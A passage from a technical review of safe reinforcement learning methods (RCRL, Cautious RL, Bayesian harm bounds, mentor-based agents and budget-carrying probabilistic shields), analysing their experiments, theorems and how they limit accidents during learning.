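The safer agents learned faster because an accident ends the episode. The agent earns a reward only at the goal, so until it first gets there, its Q-values can't guide it across the bridge. The Q-learning agents entered unsafe cells so often that they needed many episodes to reach the bridge and cross it. Agents that avoided these cells could explore further in each episode. Moldovan and Abbeel's simulated Mars rover likewise learned more with a safety constraint because it didn't get stuck early.

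However, counting episodes favours the cautious agents. Agents with Prior 2 and a 1% threshold ran out of moves in about 115 episodes, and those episodes alone took some 46,000 moves. An episode that ends in an early accident may take only a few, so the cautious agents' advantage is probably smaller when measured in moves. Episodes are the better measure if each accident destroys a robot, but moves matter more if the robot's time is the main constraint. RCRL also has to compute its risk estimates before every move, and training took longer with nine actions than with five.

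The comparison also depends on how well the designer tuned Q-learning. Mitta and colleagues don't report the size of the penalty, and the learning rate of 0.85 is high for a slippery floor. Suppose an action that usually leads towards the goal has a Q-value of 0.3, but the agent slips and receives a penalty of −1. The new value is 0.15 × 0.3 − 0.85, or about −0.8, so one slip can make a good action look much worse than it is. A lower learning rate would average over more attempts.

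### Pacman

In the Pacman test, the agent has to collect two pieces of food without being caught by a ghost. This environment has about 4,000 states, ten times as many as the bridge, and up to five times as many possible next states for each action. Mitta and colleagues used Prior 1 and a 33% threshold, and trained one agent for each of two risk horizons.

| Setting | Episodes | Wins | Losses | Loss rate |
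|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCRL, horizon of 2 steps | 311 | 234 | 77 | 24.8% |
| RCRL, horizon of 3 steps | 275 | 207 | 68 | 24.7% |
| Q-learning with a penalty | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 | 100% |

The loss rates for the two horizons are almost equal because of how training ended. Mitta and colleagues stopped each run once wins made up more than 75% of its episodes so far. Since every episode ended in a win or a loss, any run that stopped this way would have a loss rate of just under 25%, however long it took.

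Training length is therefore the only useful measure for comparing the horizons. The agent with the longer horizon needed 36 fewer episodes, which accounts for almost all of its nine fewer losses. Only one agent was trained per horizon, so this difference could be luck. The difference from Q-learning is much larger, but the Q-learning agent never won, so it never received the reward for winning.

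### The results for Cautious RL

Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the 2020 predecessor on a similar grid and a larger version of Pacman. They compared the learner with and without its safety filter.

| Task | Episodes | Failures without the filter | Failures with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid | 500 | 36.48% | 0% |
| Pacman | 20,000 | 52.69% | 10.77% |

On the grid, the learner converged after 170 episodes with the filter and 500 without it. The floor was more slippery than in the later experiment. Each move had an 85% chance of going as intended and a 15% chance of putting the agent in a random cell, chosen from its current cell and the neighbouring ones. The agent initially believed that every move would succeed.

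The designers used knowledge the agent didn't have when they set the critical probability to 0.82, close to the real chance of moving as intended. The experiment doesn't show how the filter performs when designers lack that knowledge.

The layout must have let the agent reach the target while almost always staying at least one cell away from danger. With these probabilities, an agent next to an unsafe cell has about a 3% chance of slipping into it on each move. If every episode had required even one such move, the chance of completing all 500 episodes without an accident, as the agent did, would have been about one in four million. A layout where the agent had to cross a bridge one cell wide would be a much harder test.

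The Pacman environment had four ghosts and more than 80,000 states. The filter cut failures by about four-fifths, but the paper's account of the unfiltered learner is inconsistent. According to the text, that learner first won after 80,000 episodes, whereas the results table lists a success rate of 47.31% over 20,000 episodes. These figures can't both describe the same run, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

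These results don't show whether RCRL is safer than Cautious RL. The unfiltered learner failed in 36.48% of episodes on the 2020 grid, while Q-learning failed in 66.0% on the 2023 bridge, even though the bridge was less slippery, so the tasks or the learners must differ in other ways. Running Cautious RL on the bridge would have been the most direct test of the new risk estimate, but Mitta and colleagues did not do this.

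### Missing comparisons and replications

The experiments compare RCRL with only one other method, Q-learning with a penalty. Mitta and colleagues expect similar improvements over other baselines, but they don't test this. Comparing several safe-learning methods on a small grid is feasible; *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) did so with 25 states, four actions and 20,000 episodes per algorithm. The grid was that small because one competing algorithm had to solve a large optimisation problem in every episode. The bridge has 16 times as many states, so that algorithm might have been impractical there, but faster methods could have served as baselines.

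Testing more layouts would also matter. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), a shield barely changed accidents or reward on one family of slippery grids, possibly because the pits were further from the best routes than in another family. RCRL's bridge puts danger close to the route, so a safety filter has more opportunity to help there than in many other tasks.

No one appears to have independently replicated RCRL, although Mitta and colleagues have published instructions for running their experiments. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) compares its algorithm with a method called RCRL on a grid, but there the abbreviation seems to stand for reachability-constrained reinforcement learning, a different approach.

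## What the threshold guarantees while the agent learns

On the five-action bridge, agents with a 1% threshold had an accident in 0.1% to 27.9% of their episodes, depending on the prior, so the threshold alone doesn't determine how often an agent enters an unsafe state. Yet Mitta and colleagues say in their abstract that violations are "bounded at any point during learning". Their one theorem addresses whether the agent's risk estimates eventually become accurate, not whether violations are bounded during learning.

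### The convergence theorem

Let $\rho^m(s,a)$ be the true $m$-step risk of an action, which the agent estimates as $\bar\varrho^{\,m}(s,a)$ with variance $\bar V^m(s,a)$. If the agent tries every reachable state-action pair infinitely often, then for every number $z$

$$\Pr\Big(\bar\varrho^{\,m}(s,a)\le \rho^m(s,a)+z\sqrt{\bar V^m(s,a)}\Big)\;\to\;F(z)$$

Here $F(z)$ is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is at most $z$. With enough data, the error in the estimate is therefore approximately normally distributed, with the standard deviation the agent has calculated. The estimate then lies within two standard deviations of the true risk about 95% of the time, and the standard deviation shrinks to zero as the data grow.

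To prove this, Mitta and colleagues imagine that the agent has seen $n$ outcomes of every pair. Let $\hat X$ be the observed shares of the outcomes and $t$ their true probabilities. By the central limit theorem, the gap between them is approximately normal and shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The risk polynomial $g$ is almost linear close to $t$, so the delta method carries this result over to the risk:

$$\sqrt n\,\big(g[\hat X]-g[t]\big) \to \mathcal N(0,\tau^2)$$

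Here $\tau^2$ is the variance that comes from a single observation of every pair.

The agent uses posterior means instead of observed shares, so the next step is to show that the prior stops mattering. If a slip has a true probability of 1%, Prior 2 still shifts the estimate by about 0.7 percentage points after 100 observations, compared with a random error of about 1 point. After 10,000 observations, the shift is 0.008 points and the random error is 0.1 points. The shift shrinks as $1/n$ and the random error only as $1/\sqrt n$, so the shift becomes negligible relative to the error. Finally, $n\bar V^m$ approaches $\tau^2$, so by Slutsky's theorem the agent's variance estimate can replace the true variance in the limit. This step requires $\tau^2$ to be positive, which Mitta and colleagues prove for any true risk strictly between 0 and 1.

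The proof keeps $g$ fixed, although the agent's choice of safest action can change as it learns. This matters when several actions are equally safe. In cell B, four of the five actions have the same 1% risk of slipping into the unsafe cell. The recursion uses the lowest of the four risk estimates, so with equal amounts of data on each action, its estimate for moving right from A is too low with probability about 15/16 rather than 1/2. The error still shrinks to zero, but it doesn't have the distribution given in the theorem.

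A larger problem is the theorem's assumption that the agent visits every reachable state-action pair infinitely often. These pairs include stepping off the bridge, which has a 96% chance of ending in an unsafe cell, so an agent that satisfies the assumption has infinitely many accidents. The assumption is therefore incompatible with a limit on accidents, and an agent that refuses dangerous actions does not satisfy it.

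A single estimate needs only a weaker assumption, because an action's risk depends only on the pairs in its polynomial. For moving right from A, these are that move and the safest action in B. But a refused action always appears in its own polynomial, so even the weaker assumption fails for it.

This conflict also arises outside RCRL. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a 2021 result that, in environments where mistakes may be irreversible, an agent guaranteed to become optimal in the long run must eventually try every possible sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

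### When the prior describes how environments arise

A limit on accidents holds after any finite number of steps under the strong assumption that the true transition probabilities are drawn at random from the designer's prior. The posterior mean is then the correct chance of an accident on the next step, given everything the agent has seen.

For example, suppose the agent tries an action beside an unsafe cell in each of 16,000 environments drawn from Prior 2. The mean probability of the slip is 1/16, so about 1,000 first attempts end in an accident. The remaining 15,000 environments are safer on average than the original 16,000, and about 882 of their second attempts end in an accident, a rate of 1/17, which is the posterior mean after one harmless trial.

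The agent can base its actions on earlier results without invalidating this calculation. The probability of a history is the product of the agent's choice probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The choice probabilities depend only on the history, so they are the same for every candidate environment and cancel in Bayes' rule.

Now let $N_T$ be the number of accidents in $T$ steps, and suppose every action the agent takes has a mean risk of at most $\Phi_{max}$. Adding up the chance of an accident at each step gives

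$$\mathbb E[N_T] \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\big[\bar\varrho^{\,1}(s_t,a_t)\big] \;\le\; T\,\Phi_{max}$$

The sum requires an exact mean. RCRL's recursion can give an inexact mean when a path repeats a state-action pair, but the one-step mean $\bar\varrho^{\,1}$ is always exact. The one-step mean never exceeds the $m$-step estimate, which never exceeds the upper risk estimate Φ. Any action that passes RCRL's filter therefore satisfies the condition, whatever the horizon.

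The guarantee also requires the agent to have an allowed action at every step. When the agent uses the fallback, that action's risk is added to the sum, however high it is. Under Prior 1, an untried action at the edge of an unsafe area has a mean one-step risk of 20%, so one such step adds as much to the sum as 20 steps at a 1% threshold.

The limit on expected accidents is loose. On the bridge, 500 crossings of 22 moves each take 11,000 moves, so a 1% threshold allows 110 expected accidents. If every episode used all 400 moves, the limit would be 2,000, which is useless because an accident ends the episode and 500 episodes can therefore have at most 500 accidents. The expected total can keep growing with the length of the run even if the risk of each action stays below a fixed threshold.

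### Why an average is not a promise for each environment

The expected value in this formula is an average over environments as well as over slips. For example, the untried action that can pass a 10% threshold under Prior 2 has an average risk of 19.6% in the worst tenth of the environments that the prior describes. Markov's inequality gives some protection, because it implies that the expected number of accidents can exceed ten times $T\,\Phi_{max}$ in at most 10% of the environments.

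A prior whose means are correct for the real environment isn't enough either. Prior 3 matches the slippery floor on average, but it implies that some cells are more slippery than others, so the agent treats a lucky streak as evidence that a cell is safer. After 12 harmless trials, the estimate for one slip is 1/112, or 0.89%. An agent with a threshold of 0.9% could then accept an action with a true risk of 1%. Concluding that the cell is safer would be justified on average across environments drawn from Prior 3, because some cells would be safer, but it is always wrong if every cell is equally slippery.

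The designer can check the prior by comparing the number of accidents with the running total of one-step risks. If the prior is right, the difference averages zero, and when the expected total is 10, its standard deviation is at most about 3. Thirty accidents when 10 were predicted would therefore be strong evidence that the prior is wrong, but the designer would get this evidence only after the accidents had happened.

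### The cost of a wrong prior

Suppose the agent has Prior 3 and a 5% threshold, but a particular action slips into an unsafe cell 20% of the time. Ignore the margin for uncertainty for now. If accidents arrive at exactly their true rate, the mean after $n$ trials reaches the threshold when

$$\frac{1+0.2\,n}{100+n}=0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\approx 26.7$$

The agent therefore needs about 27 trials and five accidents to learn to refuse the action. Real accidents come in whole numbers and at irregular intervals, which raises the average to about 30 trials and six accidents.

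The same calculation works for other slip rates:

| True slip rate | Trials until the mean reaches 5% | Accidents by then | 5% of the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 400 | 24 | 20 |
| 10% | 80 | 8 | 4 |
| 20% | 27 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 9 | 4.4 | 0.4 |

A small error in the prior takes much longer to detect than a large one, but in every row the agent has four more accidents than 5% of its trials. The excess is 4% of 100 because the prior has the weight of 100 observations and its mean is 4 percentage points below the threshold rate. A prior with the same mean but the weight of 1,000 observations would lead to 40 excess accidents.

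This pattern leads to a limit that holds even if the prior is wrong. Mitta and colleagues don't state it, but it follows from their filter. Let $\alpha_u$ be the total prior parameter for the unsafe outcomes of a state-action pair, and let $k$ be the number of accidents in $n$ trials of that pair. Just before the latest accident, the action passed the filter, so its mean risk was at most $\Phi_{max}$:

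$$\frac{\alpha_u+k-1}{\alpha_0+n-1}\le\Phi_{max}, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad k\;\le\;\Phi_{max}\,n+\big(\alpha_0\Phi_{max}-\alpha_u\big)+1$$

The argument is deterministic, so the number of accidents for each pair stays within this limit in any environment, as long as every action passes the filter. Under Prior 3, the limit is five accidents plus 5% of the trials with a 5% threshold, and one accident plus 1% of the trials with a 1% threshold.

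In this sense violations are bounded at any point, but the allowance applies to each pair separately. An edge of ten cells, with four actions in each that don't aim at the unsafe area, has 40 pairs, so a 5% threshold allows up to 200 accidents in addition to 5% of trials. The allowance also grows with harmless trials. After 1,000 of them, an action can cause about ten accidents in a row before a 1% threshold blocks it. The limit stops applying as soon as the agent uses the fallback.

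The margin for uncertainty can considerably reduce the number of accidents that a wrong prior leads to. In the 20% example, the untried action has Φ = 4% at a required confidence of 90%, so the agent accepts it. If the first accident comes on the fifth trial, the mean rises only to 1.9%, but Φ rises to 5.9%. If the required confidence stays at 90%, the agent almost always refuses the action after one accident, compared with about six without the margin.

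RCRL loses much of this protection because it lowers the required confidence with each visit. The illustrative schedule used earlier divides 90% by one more than the number of previous visits, so the required confidence falls to 15% after five visits. Φ is then about 2.5% after the same accident, and the agent keeps taking the action. A slower schedule would protect better against an overconfident prior but would also keep the agent away from more safe actions.

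### A harm bound from plausible theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for an upper bound on the true probability of harm, which an average over environments can't provide. They compare the agent's beliefs to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the one who is right may be outvoted. The highest probability of harm that any member predicts is an upper bound on the true risk, whichever member is right.

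If the set of theories is large enough, though, every action will be unacceptably risky under at least one of them. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider only theories that remain plausible given the data. The main step in their argument is to work out how implausible the data can make the true theory look.

They take a countable list of theories, each with a prior weight $P(i)$, and write $i^*$ for the true one. Let $W_t = 1/P(i^* \mid z_{1:t})$ be the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior weight after observations $z_1,\dots,z_t$. Bayes' rule gives

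$$W_{t+1} = W_t\;\frac{\sum_j P(j\mid z_{1:t})\,P_j(z_{t+1}\mid z_{1:t})}{P_{i^*}(z_{t+1}\mid z_{1:t})}$$

The numerator is the probability of the new observation according to all the theories together, and the denominator is its true probability. The average of the fraction is the sum, over all possible observations, of the fraction times the observation's true probability. The denominator cancels, leaving the sum of the numerators, which is at most 1. So $W_t$ does not increase on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

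Bengio and colleagues compare $W_t$ to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If such a price had more than a 10% chance of rising tenfold, a buyer who sold at that point would make money on average. Ville's inequality makes this precise for the whole future. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(i^*\mid z_{1:t})\;\ge\;\delta\,P(i^*)\quad\text{for every } t$$

For example, if the true theory starts with a weight of 10%, there is at least a 95% chance that its weight never falls below 0.5%.

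Theories are ranked by posterior weight, and the plausible set contains each theory whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. If $\alpha<\delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory stays in the set at all times. While it does, the true probability of harm is at most the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set. Because this guarantee covers all times jointly, it still holds when the agent uses the data to choose its actions.

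Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound that uses every theory. It is the largest product of a theory's posterior weight and its probability of harm, divided by $\delta P(i^*)$. The division often makes the bound too large to be useful. With the same numbers as above, a theory with a posterior weight of 20% and a 1% probability of harm makes the bound at least 40%.

### How the harm bound differs from a mean

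Suppose an agent considers two possible slip rates for an action, 1% with a weight of 98% and 20% with a weight of 2%. The mean risk is 1.4%, so an agent that uses the mean with a 5% threshold accepts the action. For 90% protection if the true rate is 20%, $\alpha$ has to be just under 0.2%. The 20% rate is then in the plausible set from the start, so the agent refuses the action without having had an accident.

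If the floor is normal, this caution keeps the agent from taking a harmless action. Eleven harmless trials would remove the 20% theory from the set, but the agent refuses to make even one. It has to learn from other actions whose outcomes the two theories predict differently, or from someone else's data. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

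A result proved for independent observations from a fixed distribution doesn't require choosing $\alpha$. If the theories are all distinct and the true one has positive prior weight, its posterior weight converges to 1, so from some point on it is the largest. The agent can then select the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. The true theory's product is no higher than the selected theory's, and its weight is no lower, so the selected theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability.

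The agent can't tell when that point has arrived. The proof gives no general rate, but the odds in favour of the true theory typically grow exponentially, at a rate that depends on how different the theories are. If the true slip rate is 20%, each trial multiplies the odds against the 1% theory by a geometric mean of about 1.5. If the true rate is 1%, each trial multiplies the odds against the 20% theory by only about 1.2. A learning agent also violates the assumption of a fixed distribution, because what it observes depends on what it has learned. One could satisfy the assumption by running a fixed policy many times and sampling transitions at random from the recordings.

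### Why a Dirichlet prior gives the truth no weight

Both bounds require $P(i^*)>0$. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes this assumption as "a sufficiently broad prior", but Prior 1 does not meet it, even though it favours no list of outcome probabilities over another. Prior 1 is continuous, so it gives each individual list probability zero, including the true one (96% and four times 1%). With $P(i^*)=0$, no positive $\alpha$ is small enough, and the harm bound does not apply. The proof for independent data also requires a countable set of theories, and Prior 1 covers uncountably many.

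If an agent gives the true theory zero weight, its beliefs may never settle, even in a simple case. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and an agent that considers only two theories, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. The agent's belief swings between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other infinitely often.

The designer could replace the density with a list of values, for example by rounding the probability of an accident to whole percentages. The true value then has a positive weight, but its size depends heavily on the prior. If the true rate of one slip is 20%, the rounded Prior 1 gives that rate a weight of about 2%. The rounded Prior 3 gives it about one in three billion, so the agent would have to keep almost every possible slip rate in its plausible set.

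Even under Prior 1, the harm bound requires many trials. With 90% protection against a true rate of 20%, an action needs about 100 harmless trials before every plausible rate is 5% or lower, whereas the expected risk alone falls to 5% after 15. True rates also rarely match the candidate rates on a grid exactly. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, the posterior can then concentrate on the theories closest to the truth, but the closest theory may imply less harm than the true one.

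*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned forum post, objects that nobody can check the positive-weight condition independently. To know that the true theory is on the list, a person must already know that the agent's model of the world is adequate, which the guarantee was supposed to establish. The objection is strongest for agents in open-ended environments. On a small grid, a designer can list the five outcomes of an action and include closely spaced values for their probabilities, even if the exact values fall between entries.

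Observations also cannot distinguish between some theories. For example, until the sensor fails, a theory about which cells are unsafe makes the same predictions as a theory about which cells the sensor reports as unsafe. With a small enough $\alpha$, both are likely to stay in the plausible set, and the agent can act cautiously under both. RCRL assumes that the agent perceives nearby unsafe states perfectly, so it avoids this problem.

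### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds in a simulated bandit, where the agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions. The agent knows ten yes-or-no features of each action. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. Rewards vary around each action's mean with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so actions with higher mean rewards are more dangerous. The limit is the average, over many random setups, of the best action's mean reward.

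There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at first, so the true theory has a prior weight of about 0.1%. An episode lasts at most 25 steps. The agent favours actions with high expected rewards, and a guardrail removes those whose estimated probability of an explosion exceeds a threshold. If the guardrail removes all ten actions, the episode ends safely. RCRL's agent cannot end an episode this way on the slippery floor.

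Averaged over 10,000 episodes, the results depended strongly on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent had few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as a guardrail that used the posterior mean, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The guardrail for independent data was about as cautious as one with a low $\alpha$, even though its assumptions did not hold. The experiment therefore doesn't show a clear practical advantage over using the posterior mean, which is what RCRL does once its margin is gone.

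A guardrail given the true theory allowed almost no explosions at low thresholds but many at a threshold of 10%. This is expected because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have about a 93% chance of causing an explosion.

A separate test without a guardrail measured how often the bound was at least as high as the true probability of harm. The theory guarantees this with a probability of at least $1-1{,}024\,\alpha$, so a 90% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below about 0.0001, and an $\alpha$ above 0.001 gives no guarantee. For larger values of $\alpha$, the bound held much more often than the theory guarantees. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, the bound was usually too low when $\alpha$ was large. The high success rate came from less dangerous actions, where overestimating the risk matters least.

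### Later work with mentors and trained predictors

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, apply a related guardrail to an AI system that learns to estimate the probability of statements in ordinary language. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much. The researchers prove that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous behind this guardrail, under assumptions about the training process and the rarity of dangerous predictors. They measure danger against the ideal Bayesian posterior given the data, and exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data. Like the limit of $T\,\Phi_{max}$, their result is relative to a belief, whereas the 2024 bound concerns the true probability of harm.

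Ebtekar and Cohen develop the idea of a mentor. Their agent also has a countable list of theories and gives positive weight to the true one. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers a large negative reward $-L$ possible. After a long period of good rewards, it has little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and a great deal to lose. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over, so the agent's fallback is as safe as the mentor.

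To learn what the mentors know, the agent starts a period of mentor control at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$, and these periods slowly get longer. With a discount factor of 0.9, after a million steps, a period lasts about 23 steps and the mentors are still in control almost a fifth of the time. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that it doesn't take a simple kind of unsafe action that the mentors would never take. However, if a mentor walks along the edge of the bridge, the agent may learn to do so too.

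A small prior weight on the truth weakens Ebtekar and Cohen's performance bound less than it weakens the harm bound. If the weight falls from one in ten to one in a billion, $\alpha$ must be 100 million times smaller to keep the same harm bound. The terms in the performance bound that depend on the weight become only nine times larger, because they grow with the logarithm of its reciprocal. If the weight is zero, as under a continuous Dirichlet prior, those terms are infinite.

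## Limiting risk over a whole run

The expected number of accidents during a run is at most the number of steps times the threshold. But if the first accident destroys the robot, the designer needs to know the probability of any accident during the run.

Suppose each step carries a risk of $p$, given that nothing has gone wrong so far. The agent gets through $T$ steps with probability $(1-p)^T$, so its chance of an accident is $1-(1-p)^T$. At 1% per step, this gives:

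| Steps | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| 22 (shortest bridge crossing) | 19.8% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 400 (longest bridge episode) | 98.2% |

RCRL agents with an accurate prior and a 1% threshold did much better than this. They had accidents in 2.9% of episodes, because they made only about three moves per episode next to an unsafe cell.

The filter checks each move separately, so it can still allow a high risk over a whole run. For an agent with Prior 3, a move along the edge of a wide unsafe area has an expected two-step risk of 1.98%. With a 2% threshold and no margin for uncertainty, the filter allows every such move. Each one has a 1% chance of slipping into the unsafe area, so a route with 22 of them has about a 20% chance of an accident.

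### Choosing the threshold

A designer can set the maximum acceptable risk by working backwards from the harm one accident does. If a crash costs $10,000 and the operator can afford to lose $100 per run on average, the chance of a crash must be at most 1% per run. Where people could get hurt, average cost may be the wrong measure, and the designer may want a much lower limit.

The limit for each decision then depends on how many decisions the run contains. Dividing a 1% risk equally over 22 moves leaves 0.045% per move, and dividing it over 400 leaves 0.0025%. The designer also has to decide what counts as a run. If each of 500 training episodes has a 1% chance of a crash, the chance of at least one crash during training is 99.3%. Keeping the risk over all of training below 1% would leave 0.002% per episode.

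These divisions rely on Boole's inequality, by which the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) uses the inequality to treat risk as a limited resource that a planner allocates among constraints, an idea it credits to Ono and Williams in 2008. Equal shares are the simplest allocation, but *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) describes them as generally conservative. On the bridge, a 5% limit shared equally over 22 moves leaves 0.23% for each, which rules out every move next to an unsafe cell. Yet an agent could make five of those moves and stay within 5% if its other moves carried no risk.

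Unequal shares can also cover a run with no fixed end. In *RECREG* (2026), the learner's action at step $t$ goes ahead only if the risk of taking it and then following a known safe policy is within that step's allowance $\epsilon_t$. Otherwise the safe policy acts. If the safe policy meets the overall limit $\epsilon$ from every starting state and the allowances add up to at most $\epsilon$, the whole run stays within $\epsilon$. For example, with a 5% limit, the allowance could start at 2.5% and halve at each step, falling to about 0.005% by the tenth. A fixed schedule like this can leave the agent with almost no allowance when it reaches the bridge, even if it has taken no risks on the way.

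A threshold on risk over the whole run also needs a risk estimate that covers the whole run. A two-step estimate can't detect a trap like the conveyor belt, however low the threshold is.

### Why the current state is not enough

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three states in a row. In each of the first two, the agent can choose a harmless action or one with a 10% chance of an accident. The third state has an unavoidable 10% risk. The total risk is 10% if the agent chooses the harmless action both times, 19% if it takes one risky action, and 27.1% if it takes two.

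With a limit of 20%, the risky action in the second state is acceptable only if the agent chose the harmless one in the first. The second state looks the same in both cases, so a filter that considers only the current state must either always allow the risky action, which permits a total risk of 27.1%, or always refuse it, which blocks an acceptable plan.

RCRL's filter does change with experience, but it doesn't keep track of how much risk the agent has already taken.

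Subtracting past costs from an allowance doesn't solve the problem either. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a choice between a rewarding action with a cost of 1 and an action with no cost, when the average cost can't exceed 0.5. The best policy picks each action half the time. A filter that checks each action separately would block the rewarding one, and so would a rule that keeps the cost of every run below 0.5. The limit applies to an average over possible runs, so the agent has to account for other possible outcomes as well as the one that occurred.

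### The violation budget

A violation budget is the maximum acceptable probability that the agent enters an unsafe state during the rest of the run. The budget is part of the agent's state, so being in a cell with 5% left is a different state from being in the same cell with 1% left. The term comes from *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), which extends the method to transition probabilities learned from data.

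Each state has a minimum achievable risk $\beta(s)$, which is the probability of ever entering an unsafe state if the agent acts as safely as possible from there. It satisfies the same kind of recursion as RCRL's risk estimate, but with no limit on the number of steps. With a budget of $b$, the agent may take action $a$ if it can give every possible next state $s'$ a budget $b'(s')$ such that

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,b'(s') \le b \qquad\text{and}\qquad b'(s') \ge \beta(s')$$

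Suppose the budget is 0.05, and an action leads to $s_1$ with probability 0.9 and to $s_2$ with probability 0.1. The minimum achievable risk is 0.01 in $s_1$ and 0.3 in $s_2$. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It calculates the least that the action needs: $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.3=0.039$.
2. Since 0.039 is less than 0.05, the action is allowed, with 0.011 to spare.
3. It divides the spare amount between the next states. If all of it goes to $s_1$, that state receives $(0.05-0.03)/0.9$, or about 0.022, and $s_2$ receives its minimum of 0.3. If all of it goes to $s_2$, that state receives 0.41 and $s_1$ keeps 0.01.
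4. It takes the action and continues with the budget of whichever state it reaches.

The agent can have a budget of 0.3 in $s_2$, six times its initial 0.05, without breaking the limit because it reaches $s_2$ only 10% of the time. That branch therefore contributes 0.03 to the total. If the agent reaches $s_1$ instead, its budget falls to 0.022 or less, although nothing has gone wrong, because the initial budget also has to cover the possibility of reaching $s_2$.

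Another action that leads to $s_2$ with probability 0.2 would need a budget of 0.068, so the agent can't choose it every time. It could pick that action at random about 38% of the time and the safer one otherwise. The average need would then be 0.05, which would use the whole budget and leave both next states with their minimums.

The agent always has an action within its remaining risk budget, because the safest action in a state $s$ needs exactly $\beta(s)$ and the agent never enters $s$ with a smaller budget. Unlike RCRL, it therefore needs no fallback that accepts unlimited risk. However, if the starting state's minimum risk exceeds the limit, no policy can meet the limit, and the designer learns this before the run begins.

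The limit holds for any number of steps, by induction. At $n=0$, a safe state has no chance of an accident, and an unsafe state has a budget of 1. Suppose the chance of an accident within $n$ steps is at most the budget in every state. The chance within $n+1$ steps is the average of the next states' chances within $n$ steps. This is at most the average of their budgets, which the rule keeps within the current state's budget.

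### A shield that carries the budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turned this rule into a shield for environments whose safety-relevant transitions are known. They compute the minimum achievable risk of every state. Repeating the recursion from zero approaches these values from below, so stopping early would make some states look safer than they are. They therefore use interval iteration, which also produces an upper bound, and require each next state's budget to be at least that state's upper bound.

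They then construct a new MDP whose states are pairs of an original state and a budget. In each new state, the agent chooses the next budgets and a probability distribution over the original actions, subject to the rule above. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then optimize reward in the new MDP without a separate safety penalty.

They prove that every policy in this MDP that depends only on the current pair keeps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state within the limit, during training as well as for the final policy. They also prove that with the exact minimum risks, the best policy in this MDP achieves as much reward as any policy that satisfies the limit. With upper bounds on those risks, the reward approaches this optimum as the bounds tighten, if some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

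The limit applies to each episode separately. At 1%, a training run of 500 episodes could have five accidents on average without violating it.

They tested the shield with PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains a neural network to choose actions. One test used the bridge grid from the RCRL experiments, but with four actions and a 1% limit on risk over a whole episode of up to 600 steps. Each move has a 4% chance of going wrong, split equally among the other three directions, so the chance of slipping in a particular direction is 1.33%. A single move along the edge of the lava, which forms the unsafe area, therefore carries more risk than the limit allows for the whole episode.

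Keeping one cell further from the lava greatly reduces the risk. If there is lava on only one side and the agent retreats after a first slip, an accident takes two slips. Each move then carries a risk of about 0.018%, so the budget covers about 55 moves, well above the 22 in the shortest crossing.

The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training on every task and earned close to the maximum reward of 1 on both versions of the bridge. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared it with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two algorithms that learn to satisfy a safety constraint but don't guarantee it during training. Both seemed to learn the constraint but earned less reward. Even with the permitted risk raised to 50%, neither converged on the bridges within a million steps, whereas the shielded agent needed at most 100,000 steps on any task with the original limits.

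### What the budget costs

The 400-cell bridge becomes an MDP with infinitely many states, because the budget can take any value between the minimum risk and 1. If a designer rounded budgets to 100 levels so that the agent could use a table, there would be up to 40,000 states, and an action with four possible outcomes would have up to 100 million combinations of next budgets. A neural network avoids listing these combinations, but it still has to learn how to divide the budget well.

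The shielded agent learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO on most tasks and much more slowly on the bridges. RCRL's cautious agents, by contrast, had usually learned faster than Q-learning, because an accident ended the episode. On the bridges, unshielded PPO almost immediately learned to go straight up through the lava, which suggests that entering it did not end the episode. If so, PPO could take this shortcut while the shielded agent had to find the longer route.

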